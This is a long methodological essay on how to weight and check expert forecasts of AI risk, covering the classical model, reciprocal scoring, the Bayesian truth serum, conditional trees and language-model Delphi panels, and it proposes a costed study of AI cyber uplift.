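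Waiting to see whether AI causes human extinction can't settle whether the tournament's superforecasters or its experts judged that risk better. If humanity survives AI until 2100, the odds in favor of the superforecasters will rise from even to only 1.03 to 1. To reach 20 to 1, about 112 civilizations like ours would all have to survive. Extinction would move the odds to about 8 to 1 in favor of the experts, but nobody would be left to use that evidence.

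The classical model has the same problem with the extremes of a distribution. Suppose two experts both give $100 million as their median for the rise in yearly cyber losses and $400 million as their 95% quantile. One assumes a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The other thinks that, above $400 million, the chance of exceeding an amount halves each time the amount doubles. The first expert's chance of a rise above $10 billion is about 1 in 40 million, and the second's is 1 in 500. If their medians and 95% quantiles also match on the seed questions, they will get the same score. Asking for a 99.9% quantile would reveal the difference, but with 20 seed questions a calibrated expert would expect only 0.02 true values above it, so the analyst couldn't tell who was right.

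Very small probabilities are also hard to state. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question used percentages and about 1 in 15 million when it used odds. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expects the effect to be smaller for people who are used to probabilities. But the tournament's two groups gave estimates of extinction risk from AI that differed by only a factor of eight, so even a much weaker effect could matter.

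### Scoring experts on each step

Analysts can get around the shortage of cases by breaking the risk into steps they can observe and weighting the experts separately on each. SaferAI already breaks its cyber risks into steps, though it weights all the experts equally. Each step is more likely than the whole sequence, so each case provides more information. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% might give each of three steps a 10% chance, while one who puts it at 1% might give each a 21.5% chance. If a step happens in a tenth of cases, about 64 cases are enough to favor the first forecaster by 20 to 1. Companies see far more cases than that every year for many steps of a cyberattack.

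This approach also lets the analyst use each expert's estimates only for the steps that expert judges well. But the overall estimate then combines steps from different people, and the probability of each step depends on the ones before it. One expert may think that attackers rarely get into a network but nearly always succeed once inside, because only the most skilled get that far. Another may think that getting in is easy and the rest is hard. Multiplying the first expert's probability for getting in by the second's for what follows gives a total that both would consider too low. The analyst has to specify exactly what has happened before each step, and good scores on the separate steps don't show that the estimates are consistent with each other.

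A more serious limit is that experts may disagree most about a step nobody can observe. In the follow-up project, the skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried participants an 88% chance, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. If an AI catastrophe requires such systems, the chance of catastrophe once they exist is

Worried participants: 25% / 88% = 28%

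Skeptics: 0.1% / 90% = 0.11%

The two estimates still differ by a factor of about 250 after the risk is split into steps. Testing who best predicts AI's capabilities would barely change the disagreement. Splitting the risk helps much more with ransomware losses, where most of the steps happen often, than with extinction, where the last step has never happened.

### Asking about evidence instead of probability

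Another response is to stop asking experts for a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that one number mixes up randomness and ignorance. In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Belief is how much the evidence supports an outcome. For a star it is 1/6, because at least one of the six sides has a star. Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against the outcome. For a star it is 4/6, because only two sides definitely have no star. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

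Lohn records an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N). He suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

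The extra questions can reveal differences between experts that their probabilities don't show. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have numbers of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, meaning she thinks she knows all she needs to and that the evidence is mostly against it. Another expert who gives 25% might have 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, meaning he knows almost nothing either way. Lohn also shows that the skeptics and the worried participants in the follow-up project could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked them the extra questions.

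Combining the answers is also difficult, because the result depends heavily on what the experts meant and on whether their evidence is independent. Suppose two experts say they are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the method treats their evidence as independent and gives a combined Belief of 32%, with a Plausibility of 100%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is 4.2% by one standard rule and 3% by another. A plain average of the two probabilities would be 17.5%. Experts who have read the same papers can hardly claim that their evidence is independent. Lohn calls the choice between rules that can give strange and varied results an important shortcoming.

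He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are experts' attempts to quantify the unknowable. They may be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had less practice with them. He recommends them mainly because they make uncertainty easier to think about and communicate. This helps when a policymaker has to decide whether to pay for more research or act now, because research can reduce ignorance but not randomness.

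Analysts could test these judgments on seed questions, but they would need a new score. They could ask an expert for Belief and Plausibility on 100 yes-or-no questions, then check whether the share of events that happened fell between the expert's average Belief and average Plausibility. An expert who always gave a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1 would pass without saying anything useful, so the score would also have to penalize wide gaps, much as Cooke's information score does. Even then, a good score would show only that the expert could judge the evidence on questions with known answers.

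A simpler alternative is to keep both groups' probabilities and see whether the decision depends on which one is right. Karger recommends this, and according to Rodriguez and Harris, the choice between the two made a large difference to Clancy's results on whether faster scientific progress is worth the risks. Suppose a policy would halve the chance of extinction from AI. It would lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points on the experts' estimate and by 0.19 points on the superforecasters'. A government that would adopt the policy for any reduction above 0.1 points can go ahead without knowing which group is right, but one that requires a full point can't. The true risk may also lie outside the range between the two estimates, as Karger warns, so a decision that is the same under both could still be wrong.

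## What can check experts when no answer will arrive?

Even if nobody will ever learn the answer to a target question, an analyst can compare an expert's judgment with, for example, another group's forecast, the expert's reputation or a language model's estimate. The expert's answers may be incoherent (they contradict one another), dishonest (they differ from what the expert believes), or coherent and honest but wrong about the world. This last fault is the hardest to find without seed questions.

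### Predicting another team's forecast

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate. The closer a forecaster's estimate is to the other team's median, the larger her prize. The organizer can calculate the prizes as soon as the forecasts are in, even for questions about the year 2100.

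In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win only if all three give the same number. If all three expect the others to say 0, they can win without doing any work. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the modeling, and that anyone who does it will get the same number, their best choice is to do the modeling too.

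Karger and colleagues discuss several ways this can fail. Forecasters may be lazy or collude with a friend on the other team. They may copy a bias they expect in the other team, or ignore evidence they think it hasn't seen. Large teams are less likely to miss evidence. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But the prize depends on the team's median, so whoever finds the article must persuade many of her teammates.

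In June 2021, they tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of the month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups with different rules for winning $100 prizes. The table shows how many standard deviations the typical participant's error was above or below the lottery group's average, so lower numbers are better.

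| How people won the prizes | Error of median forecasts | Error of all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Being closest to the true answers | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Being closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Both incentives produced better forecasts than the lottery. On median forecasts, the difference between the two incentives could easily have been due to chance. On all five quantiles, which matter more for measuring uncertainty, the people rewarded for accuracy did significantly better.

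The study tested reciprocal scoring under favorable conditions. Its superforecasters were competing to be accurate about outcomes that would soon be known, so predicting their forecasts was almost the same as predicting the truth. When two teams predict each other's forecasts on a question that will never be resolved, nothing outside the teams keeps either of them close to the truth.

The paper's mathematical model assumes that each forecaster's information is right on average. Suppose instead that everyone's information is off by the same amount b. If the truth is θ, both teams' medians will be close to θ + b, so the gap between them will be close to zero however large b is. The forecasters then win nearly the full prize for an answer that is wrong by b.

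A second study may have suffered from such a shared error. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change them. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. That was within their stated uncertainty, at about the 75% quantile. Their median for all of 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The teams' agreement about policies gave no indication that their forecasts of deaths were far too low.

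Reciprocal scoring seems better at keeping people honest. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterward, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their forecasts differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. These are self-reports, but they don't suggest widespread gaming.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using the method for extinction risk. They call it a silver standard, compared with the gold standard of real outcomes, and warn that teams may agree because they share misconceptions.

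Another difficulty arises when groups already know they disagree. If the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had rewarded each group for predicting the other's median, a superforecaster who knew the experts' views would have had to put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3% to win, whatever she believed. Putting members of both groups on each team would avoid this. But two teams with the same mix of opinions would probably agree, and their agreement would not be evidence about which group is right.

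### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction methods score people's answers by comparing them with other people's. The simplest version rewards matching answers. Karger and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Waggoner and Chen that this draws out only common knowledge, so an expert who knows something unusual has a reason to withhold it.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, instead rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Each expert answers a question and also estimates what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share. (The average is a geometric mean, so the predicted shares don't quite add up to 100%.)

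Suppose an analyst asks a large group of experts whether an AI model raises yearly cyber losses by more than $100 million. They all know that either 60% or 20% of them privately think so, and consider the two cases equally likely. An expert who thinks yes takes her own opinion as a sign that yes is common. By Bayes' rule, she puts the chance of the 60% case at 75% and expects half the group to say yes. An expert who thinks no expects a third to say yes. If everyone answers honestly and 60% say yes, the scores are

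Yes: ln(60% / 42.5%) = 0.34

No: ln(40% / 56.1%) = −0.34

If only 20% say yes, the same calculation gives −0.59 for yes and 0.24 for no. The expert who thinks yes therefore expects a score of

0.75 × 0.34 + 0.25 × (−0.59) = 0.11

if she answers honestly, and −0.19 if she says no. An expert who thinks no expects 0.05 for an honest answer and −0.28 for saying yes. Honesty is the best policy for both, as long as the others are honest. The full method also scores the predictions themselves, which gives people a reason to make them carefully.

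This calculation doesn't use the actual rise in losses, so the experts would get the same scores whether it was $10 million or $1 billion. The original proof also assumes a very large number of respondents with the same starting beliefs. In a panel of nine, like SaferAI's, one changed answer would move the shares by 11 percentage points. Karger and colleagues mention evidence that the method makes people more honest in online surveys, but a small panel of specialists is a different setting.

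The same comparison can expose a majority's error when a minority knows the answer. If you ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most people to get it wrong. "No" is therefore more common than people predicted, and it is correct. This method requires some people to know the answer and to know that others don't. An expert who is alone in worrying about AI, or in not worrying, may also expect others to disagree, but that doesn't mean she is right.

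### Peer ratings and citations

An analyst could instead ask the experts whose judgment among them they trust. In a few studies, the group's rankings of its own members were negatively correlated with performance on the seed questions, which is worse than the mismatch Colson and Cooke reported. These studies are too few to show that respected experts are generally worse judges of uncertainty, but they don't support using peer ratings as weights.

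Researchers have also tried weighting experts by how often other people cite their work, and these weights did about as well as equal weights. Citation weights also give well-known people more influence, which breaks Cooke's fairness condition by letting reputation count.

### Near-term questions that would change a long-run forecast

Conditional trees link a long-run risk to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. Analysts use them to find near-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then described events that would change that estimate, usually at three dates before then. The researchers turned the interviewees' ideas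 into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own forecasts of extinction.

The value of a question depends on how likely the event is and how much the answer would change the forecaster's estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%. One event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 2%, while its absence would lower it to 0.75%. On average, learning the answer would move her estimate by 0.4 percentage points. Another event would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening, so learning that answer would move her estimate by about 0.1 points on average. The first question is therefore worth more. McCaslin and colleagues use a related measure, the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that she expects the answer to remove.

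They compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among later questions, theirs were on average 11 times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The ninefold result is encouraging but weak evidence. It comes from eight people from a group that mostly doubted AI was a serious risk, and they made some of their forecasts in under a minute. The website questions were also a weak baseline, because people may follow them for reasons unrelated to extinction. Even the most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, would remove only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best website question.

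A more basic problem is that the measure relies on forecasters to predict their own reactions. Someone who says that an event would double her estimate may explain it away when it happens. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking for this when the first questions resolve in 2030.

Conditional trees are already useful for finding incoherent forecasts. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%, gives an earlier event a 20% chance, and says the event would raise the risk to 10%. That path alone contributes 20% × 10%, or 2%, more than her total. The analyst can point this out during the interview and ask which number she wants to change.

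### Panels of language models

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the human experts in a Delphi study with language models. Five copies of a model, each with a different professional role, estimate a quantity and give reasons. Another copy writes an anonymous summary of the answers, and the five then revise their estimates. Running SaferAI's ransomware questions this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11, compared with eight weeks and about $10,000 for the human study.

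Since the real targets have no known answers, Lorenz and Fritz set conditions that any reliable panel should meet. The panel should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve when it receives relevant evidence. The summary of their February version lists agreement with human experts as a third condition, but in the body of the paper they treat it only as supporting evidence, because human experts can be wrong.

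To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark, gave the panel the other results and asked it to estimate the missing one. Across three benchmarks and two models, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates' correlations with the true rates were 0.87 to 0.95 in the February version of the paper and 0.91 to 0.98 in a revised version. The panels also met the condition about evidence, because the correlation on Cybench was close to zero or negative when Lorenz and Fritz removed all descriptions of the benchmark and the agents.

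Estimates can correlate perfectly with the true rates and still be poorly calibrated, as estimates of 40%, 50% and 60% would be if the true rates were 10%, 20% and 30%. The panels were much better at giving a best guess than at judging their own uncertainty. Their average estimates were fairly close to the truth, with typical errors of 4.5 to 5 percentage points on Cybench, but their ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time.

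The task was also easier than estimating the effect of AI on crime, because it involved filling in a missing benchmark score from similar scores rather than judging how criminals will use a new tool. On one benchmark, agents detected at most 12.5% of software flaws but patched between 25% and 90%, so simply guessing the average for each type of task gave a correlation of 0.79.

The models don't seem to have memorized the answers. Two of the benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended. For Cybench, which came out earlier, Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the scores without giving them any other results. Their errors were 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, three to four times as large as the panels' errors. The panels did almost as well on agents whose results came out after the training data ended.

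### Agreement with unchecked experts

Agreement with human experts is hard to interpret when nobody has checked the humans' estimates. In SaferAI's pilot, the two groups of experts differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the hacking puzzles. GPT-5.1 was on average only 5 points from the group that expected AI to help criminals more, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from the other group. GPT-5.1's estimates may be accurate, or they and the closer group's estimates may both give hacking puzzles too much weight. Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from the same group, so an analyst who ran only one model would have reached a conclusion about how well such panels match human experts that depended on which model they chose.

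Language models also learn from many of the papers and reports that human experts read. When a model and an expert give the same estimate, both may be relying on the same source, as the radiation experts all relied on data from the atomic bomb survivors. Agreement is stronger evidence when the experts have been accurate on seed questions.

Lorenz and Fritz make one such comparison, with a 2019 study of melting ice sheets that used the classical model. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2050 under high warming, the human experts' equal-weight median was 120 millimeters, and the published performance-weighted median was close to that. Both AI models' medians were about 65 millimeters, even though the study's results could have been in their training data. This doesn't prove the models wrong, since nobody has observed the 2050 value, but the comparison with the best-tested experts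 was one of the least reassuring.

The models' discussions could make a good answer worse. According to SaferAI's ransomware sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000 on average. In each panel, four of the five copies misread a question about the size of the payments and multiplied the two figures, starting from $165,000. One copy of Opus 4.1 had correctly answered $575,000, but it cut its estimate to $275,000 after seeing the others' average. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording and ran the panels again, every copy started close to $550,000. Repeating the exercise would have been much harder with a panel of busy specialists.

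Giving the copies different roles also added little variety. After the discussion round on the ransomware questions, copies of the same model in different roles differed by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while different models in the same role differed by 4.4. A panel of five copies is closer to one opinion than to five, so analysts should use several models and look at their first-round answers, before discussion has narrowed the differences.

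*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar Delphi process for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. Language models estimate the probability that each of the argument's most basic claims is true, and the analyst combines these into a probability for the whole argument. If seven independent claims must all be true, each needs a probability of about 99.3% to give 95% overall (0.993^7 ≈ 0.952). If each were really 95% likely, the overall probability would be 70%. An error of four or five percentage points, typical of the Cybench panels, would be far too large here.

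Barrett and colleagues value the process because other people can repeat it and inspect the reasoning. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that analysts could reach such high confidence in claims about uncertain future events, and they recommend that outsiders search the safety case for flaws too. Outsiders could find a missing claim, which more precise probabilities for the existing claims would not reveal.

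### What each method can detect

The table ranks the methods by how much they could reveal about error, which matters most when choosing whose estimate to use.

| Method | Incoherence | Dishonesty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional trees | Yes, by comparing one person's forecasts | No | In near-term forecasts, once the answers arrive |
| Language-model panels | Partly, by asking again in other words | No | Misread questions, and errors that the models don't share |
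| Reciprocal scoring | No | Discourages it if forecasters trust the other team | Only errors that differ between teams |
| Bayesian truth serum | No | Discourages it under strict assumptions | Only if a minority knows better |
| Peer ratings and citations | No | No | No good evidence that they do |

Conditional trees rank first only because they produce questions with real answers, and those answers may be weak evidence about the long-run risk. Language-model panels rank second because analysts can test them on known answers and rerun them cheaply, but a difference between a model's answer and an expert's doesn't show which is wrong. Reciprocal scoring and the Bayesian truth serum are better suited to encouraging honest work. With any of these methods, an analyst could still miss an error that the experts, their colleagues and the models all share.

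## What study would show whether the method works for AI?

The study would need to score AI experts on one set of questions, use the scores to weight their answers to a second set, and wait until the correct answers to the second set are known. Sarma and colleagues call for much of this in their RAND report. They want frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, and a method for turning the results into "credibility weights" for longer-term predictions. They cite evidence that weighting people by track record can substantially improve forecasts, but they consider how to do this for distant questions an open problem. They see no empirical basis yet for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting should count for more. They also want independent groups to test the influential forecasting models.

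The study below is a proposal. It combines published guidance with parts of earlier studies, and some of its numbers are assumptions.

### The questions and the panel

The study covers cyber uplift, which is how much AI models help attackers. SaferAI began with cyber offense in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* because AI is already raising the risk there and the harm is easy to quantify. Each expert answers 30 seed questions, which resolve within six months, and 24 target questions, which resolve 6 to 24 months after the interviews.

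| Subfield | Cluster (5 seeds, 4 targets) | Example of a seed | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| What models can do | Hacking tests | A new model's score on unpublished simulated networks | The best score a year later |
| What models can do | Software flaws | How many of 40 planted flaws a model finds | How many a later model finds and fixes |
| What people can do | Working times | How long professionals take to break into a test network | How long they take on a harder one |
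| What people can do | Help from AI | The result of another group's small trial | AI's effect on one stage of an attack, in the study's own trial |
| Crime and defense | Reported losses | Ransomware complaints in one state next quarter | The national total next year |
| Crime and defense | Repairs | How fast firms fix a newly published flaw | The same figure 18 months later |

The three subfields need 30 seeds, because Cooke and Goossens set a minimum of ten for each. Each subfield has two clusters so that the answers come from different sources of data. Most of the answers don't exist yet when the experts give their forecasts. According to Colson and Cooke, the experts in the Great Lakes study likewise estimated figures for 2006 that two federal agencies published later.

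Only one cluster is about total losses from crime. Colson and Cooke cite a warning that it may be impossible to predict outcomes that depend heavily on human behavior, and the number of criminals who take up a new tool is such an outcome. The other clusters cover things researchers can test or count more directly.

The panel has 16 people: four each from AI companies, universities and security firms, and four superforecasters. This mix allows a direct comparison of AI knowledge and forecasting skill. Panels in the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed had between 4 and 21 experts, so 16 is large but not unusual. Few of the 16 will know all six clusters well, so the study uses item weights, which give experts less influence on questions where their ranges are wide.

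The costly trial provides the four targets in the fourth cluster. Sixty people with some technical training each spend 20 hours attacking simulated networks, and the researchers randomly choose who may use an AI model. They measure progress at four stages of the attack because, if they counted only complete successes, the result could depend on one or two people, as it did in Active Site's laboratory trial. This cluster matters most because, like the question about cyber losses, it concerns what difference AI makes.

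### What performance weights have to beat

Performance weights face four rivals, and the analysts write down the rules for all of them before the interviews.

Equal weighting averages the 16 distributions. The median takes the middle expert's value at each quantile, so one outlying expert has little effect on it. Colson and Cooke describe research in which the median worked well when experts were independent and well calibrated, but averages did better otherwise.

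The third rival is a crowd from a public forecasting site, with users weighted by their past accuracy on AI questions. Accuracy on other subjects wouldn't be enough. Sarma and colleagues report that in Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark exercise, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, while the professional superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

Simple trend extrapolation extends past data and sets its range from the size of its past errors. For the trial, which has no trend, it uses the average result of earlier trials. If this rule performs best, the funder could save the experts' fees on questions of this kind.

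Quantile loss is a fairer way to judge the contest than Cooke's combined score (calibration times information), because the classical model chooses its cut-off to maximize that score. The calibration score also needs a whole set of answers, so it can't be used to compare forecasts on a single question. Suppose a forecast's 95% quantile for a test score is 60 points. If the AI model scores 70, the loss is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If it scores 50, the loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The analyst does the same for the 50% and 5% quantiles, multiplying by 0.50 and 0.05 respectively when the answer is above the quantile and by 0.50 and 0.95 when it is below, then adds the three losses. Forecasters minimize their expected loss by giving honest quantiles, and a needlessly wide range increases the loss. To compare questions with different units, the analyst divides each loss by the width of the equal-weight forecast's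 90% interval.

### Leaving out clusters and splitting by date

The cross-validation studies divided seed questions without regard to subject. When the answers depend on one another, this can make performance weights look better than they are. Suppose two experts are equally skilled, but one expected faster progress, and a surprisingly good model makes her look better on all five seed questions about hacking tests. If a random split holds out one of the five, the training set will almost certainly include some of the others. The analyst then gives her more weight because of the surprise, and counts her success on the held-out question, which came from the same surprise, as evidence that the weights work.

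If the analyst holds out 5 of the 30 seeds at random, the chance that a given held-out question has no others from its cluster in the training set is

(4/29) × (3/28) × (2/27) × (1/26) ≈ 1 in 24,000

The main test therefore leaves out the target's whole cluster. To forecast a target about hacking tests, the analyst sets the weights using only the 25 seeds from the other five clusters. An expert can't gain weight for that forecast from a lucky guess about hacking tests, but could still gain it by luck if one model surprises everyone in several clusters at once.

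Splitting by date deals with part of that problem. The analyst publishes the weights at six months, before any target resolves, so later events can't affect them. The split also tests whether an expert who did well because she understood the models available at the time keeps doing well after new ones arrive. A regulator would use the method the same way, because it would have to weight experts by their past results.

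Leaving out clusters makes the test harder than actual use, where an analyst would include the most relevant seeds. The study should therefore also report results with all 30 seeds. If performance weights do better only with all 30, they may still be useful where closely related seed questions exist, but the study will not have shown that accuracy carries over from one subject to another.

### How large a difference the study could detect

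The simplest test is to count the targets on which performance weights have a lower loss than equal weights. If the two methods are equally good, each has a 50% chance of having the lower loss on any given target.

The 24 targets are worth fewer than 24 tosses because those in the same cluster are related. With a correlation of 0.3 within clusters and none between them, each group of four is worth 4/(1 + 3 × 0.3) = 2.1 independent targets, so six groups are worth about 12. The probability of ten or more heads in 12 tosses is

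(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 1.9%

Performance weights would win nine or more of the 12 by chance 7.3% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit, so they must win at least ten.

In the test by Eggstaff and colleagues, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth 74% of the time. That measure differs from the one in this study, but it gives a rough idea of what to hope for. If the true win rate here is also 74%, one round of the study has only a 36% chance of reaching ten wins. More rounds, with new questions each time, would improve the odds.

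| Rounds | Targets | Equivalent independent targets | Wins needed | Chance of success if true win rate is 60% | If 74% | If 87% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 12 | 10 | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| 2 | 48 | 24 | 17 | 19% | 73% | 99% |
| 3 | 72 | 36 | 24 | 26% | 88% | Over 99% |

One round could reliably detect only an enormous advantage, so the study should include three. Even with three, it would probably miss a small advantage. Adding experts wouldn't solve this, because the number of separate outcomes limits what the study can detect. The study would also be less able to detect an advantage if clusters were related to one another, or if the rounds were so close together that the answers in all of them depended on the same AI models.

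### Results that would settle the matter

The researchers should publish the following rules before the first interview. The counts are for all three rounds.

| Verdict | Results |
|---|---|
| Supports transfer | Performance weights beat equal weights on at least 48 of 72 targets, have a lower average loss than all four rivals, and miss fewer than 16 answers with their 90% intervals |
| Counts against transfer | They lose to equal weights or to trend extrapolation on at least 48 targets, or miss 16 or more answers |
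| Undecided | Anything else |

Winning on 48 of 72 targets is the same share as the 24 wins in 36 from the power calculation. The limit on misses guards against narrow forecasts that win often but fail badly. Sixteen misses in 72 is the same share as eight in 36, and perfectly calibrated forecasts have about a 2% chance of eight or more misses on 36 independent targets.

The result should also count as undecided if the win disappears when the analyst drops a single cluster, or if the method wins everywhere except in the trials. Three trials with four targets each give only about as much information as six independent answers. That is too little for a separate verdict, but a poor result in the trials would be a reason to doubt the weights on questions about what AI adds.

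The undecided verdict is quite likely. If performance weights really win 60% of the time, the study will fail to show it about three times in four. Requiring them to beat all four rivals makes success even less likely, but it also makes them less likely to pass by luck. Success would support using the weights only on cyber questions over about two years.

### What it would cost

Each expert spends about 40 hours on the study. Training takes two days, as it did in the nuclear studies, and preparation and written rationales take another two. Answering the 54 questions takes six hours, or just under seven minutes per question, split into two equal sessions because Cooke and Goossens limit an interview to four hours. Feedback takes two more hours.

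The table values everyone's time at $150 an hour, the rate METR paid the programmers in its first trial. The analysts' hours and the cost of running the trial are assumptions.

| Item, for one round | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16 people × 40 hours | $96,000 |
| Analysts | 1,500 hours | $225,000 |
| Outside reviewers | 3 people × 40 hours | $18,000 |
| Participants in the trial | 60 people × 20 hours | $180,000 |
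| Running the trial | Assumed equal to participants' pay | $180,000 |
| Total | | $699,000 |

Three rounds would cost about $2.1 million. At the rate of SaferAI's ransomware study, about $1,100 per expert, the panel would cost about $18,000 instead of $96,000, but the analysts and the trial would still account for most of the total.

The NRC's guidance, NUREG-2255, can help decide where the proposed study should save money. Its options for meetings range from individual interviews and remote calls to three or more in-person workshops, and reviewers can either check the work near the end or follow it throughout. The study should save on meetings after the training, because experts who debate their numbers give the analyst fewer separate opinions to weight. It should pay for continuous review, because reviewers can't fix a badly worded seed question after its answer is known.

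Without the trial, a round costs $339,000, slightly less than the trial. A panel is therefore poor value if the funder wants only the four answers the trial provides. The NRC advises analysts to collect data whenever they can and not to choose expert judgment just because it seems cheaper. A panel is worthwhile when it covers many questions, or questions that no trial can answer.

### Choosing which target to measure

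A funder who can afford only one trial should choose the one most likely to improve a decision. SaferAI suggests using risk models to find the largest sources of uncertainty and directing evaluations there. That is a good start, but resolving a large uncertainty may not change what anyone does. Analysts can account for this by calculating the value of information, which is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision maker knew the uncertain quantity beforehand.

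Suppose a government could require a safeguard that costs $50 million a year and prevents half of the cyber losses an AI model adds. To keep the numbers simple, say the panel gives a 70% chance that the model adds $40 million and a 30% chance that it adds $300 million. On average the safeguard prevents

0.7 × $20 million + 0.3 × $150 million = $59 million

This is $9 million more than it costs, so the government should require it. If it knew which case was true, it would require the safeguard only in the second, for an average gain of

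0.3 × ($150 million − $50 million) = $30 million

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth $30 million − $9 million = $21 million.

A real trial can give the wrong answer. If this one points to the right case 80% of the time, there is a 24% chance that the government correctly requires the safeguard, gaining $100 million, and a 14% chance that it requires it needlessly, losing $30 million. The average gain is $19.8 million, which is $10.8 million more than without the trial and about 30 times the trial's price in the table above. A trial that couldn't change the government's choice would have no value for this decision, however uncertain its result.

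The calculation depends on the experts' weights, which the study is testing. If different weights cut the chance of the $300 million case from 30% to 10%, the safeguard would no longer look worthwhile, and the trial's value would fall to $2.6 million. That is still far above its price, so the funder could go ahead without knowing which weights were better. When the decision does depend on the weights, the funder should compare the trials under both sets before choosing.

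The Great Lakes study shows why the largest uncertainties deserve attention. It estimated yearly losses from invasive species at $138.3 million, including $106 million in sport fishing and only $5.3 million in commercial fishing. The experts saw a 5% chance that sport fishing losses were above $800 million. Over 50 years, avoidable losses came to $1.45 billion, while the shipping route saved $1.41 billion in transport costs. Because these totals were so close, better data on sport fishing could easily have reversed the comparison, while better data on commercial fishing probably would not have. The researchers left out wildlife viewing because the experts were so unsure about it, although it might have mattered too.

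### Conflicts of interest and public reasons

AI company employees know a lot about the models, but their employers may gain from a low estimate of the risk. Cooke and Goossens imagine a toxicologist at a drug company who worries about having his name beside his estimates: "if you want the company viewpoint, ask the president of the company." For this reason, they identify experts only by number when they publish estimates and reasons. Their rule seems better for this panel than the NRC's practice of publishing experts' names with their judgments, because employees who had to answer in public might give their company's position. But the panel would have only four company employees, so the analyst would have to make sure that the written reasons don't identify them.

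One expert can also end up with all the weight. Colson and Cooke found that item weights relied on a single expert in 13 of their 33 studies, and global weights did in 15. If that expert worked for the company whose model was under review, critics would have good reason to object. The study should also publish each result recalculated without its most heavily weighted expert, and everyone should disclose possible conflicts at the start, as the NRC requires of experts.

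No AI company should pay for the study or hold the answers to its questions. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and could see most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. An outside group should keep the seed answers. Cooke and Goossens would prefer that even the analyst not know them during the interviews, so that she can't accidentally give hints.

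### Keeping the estimates current

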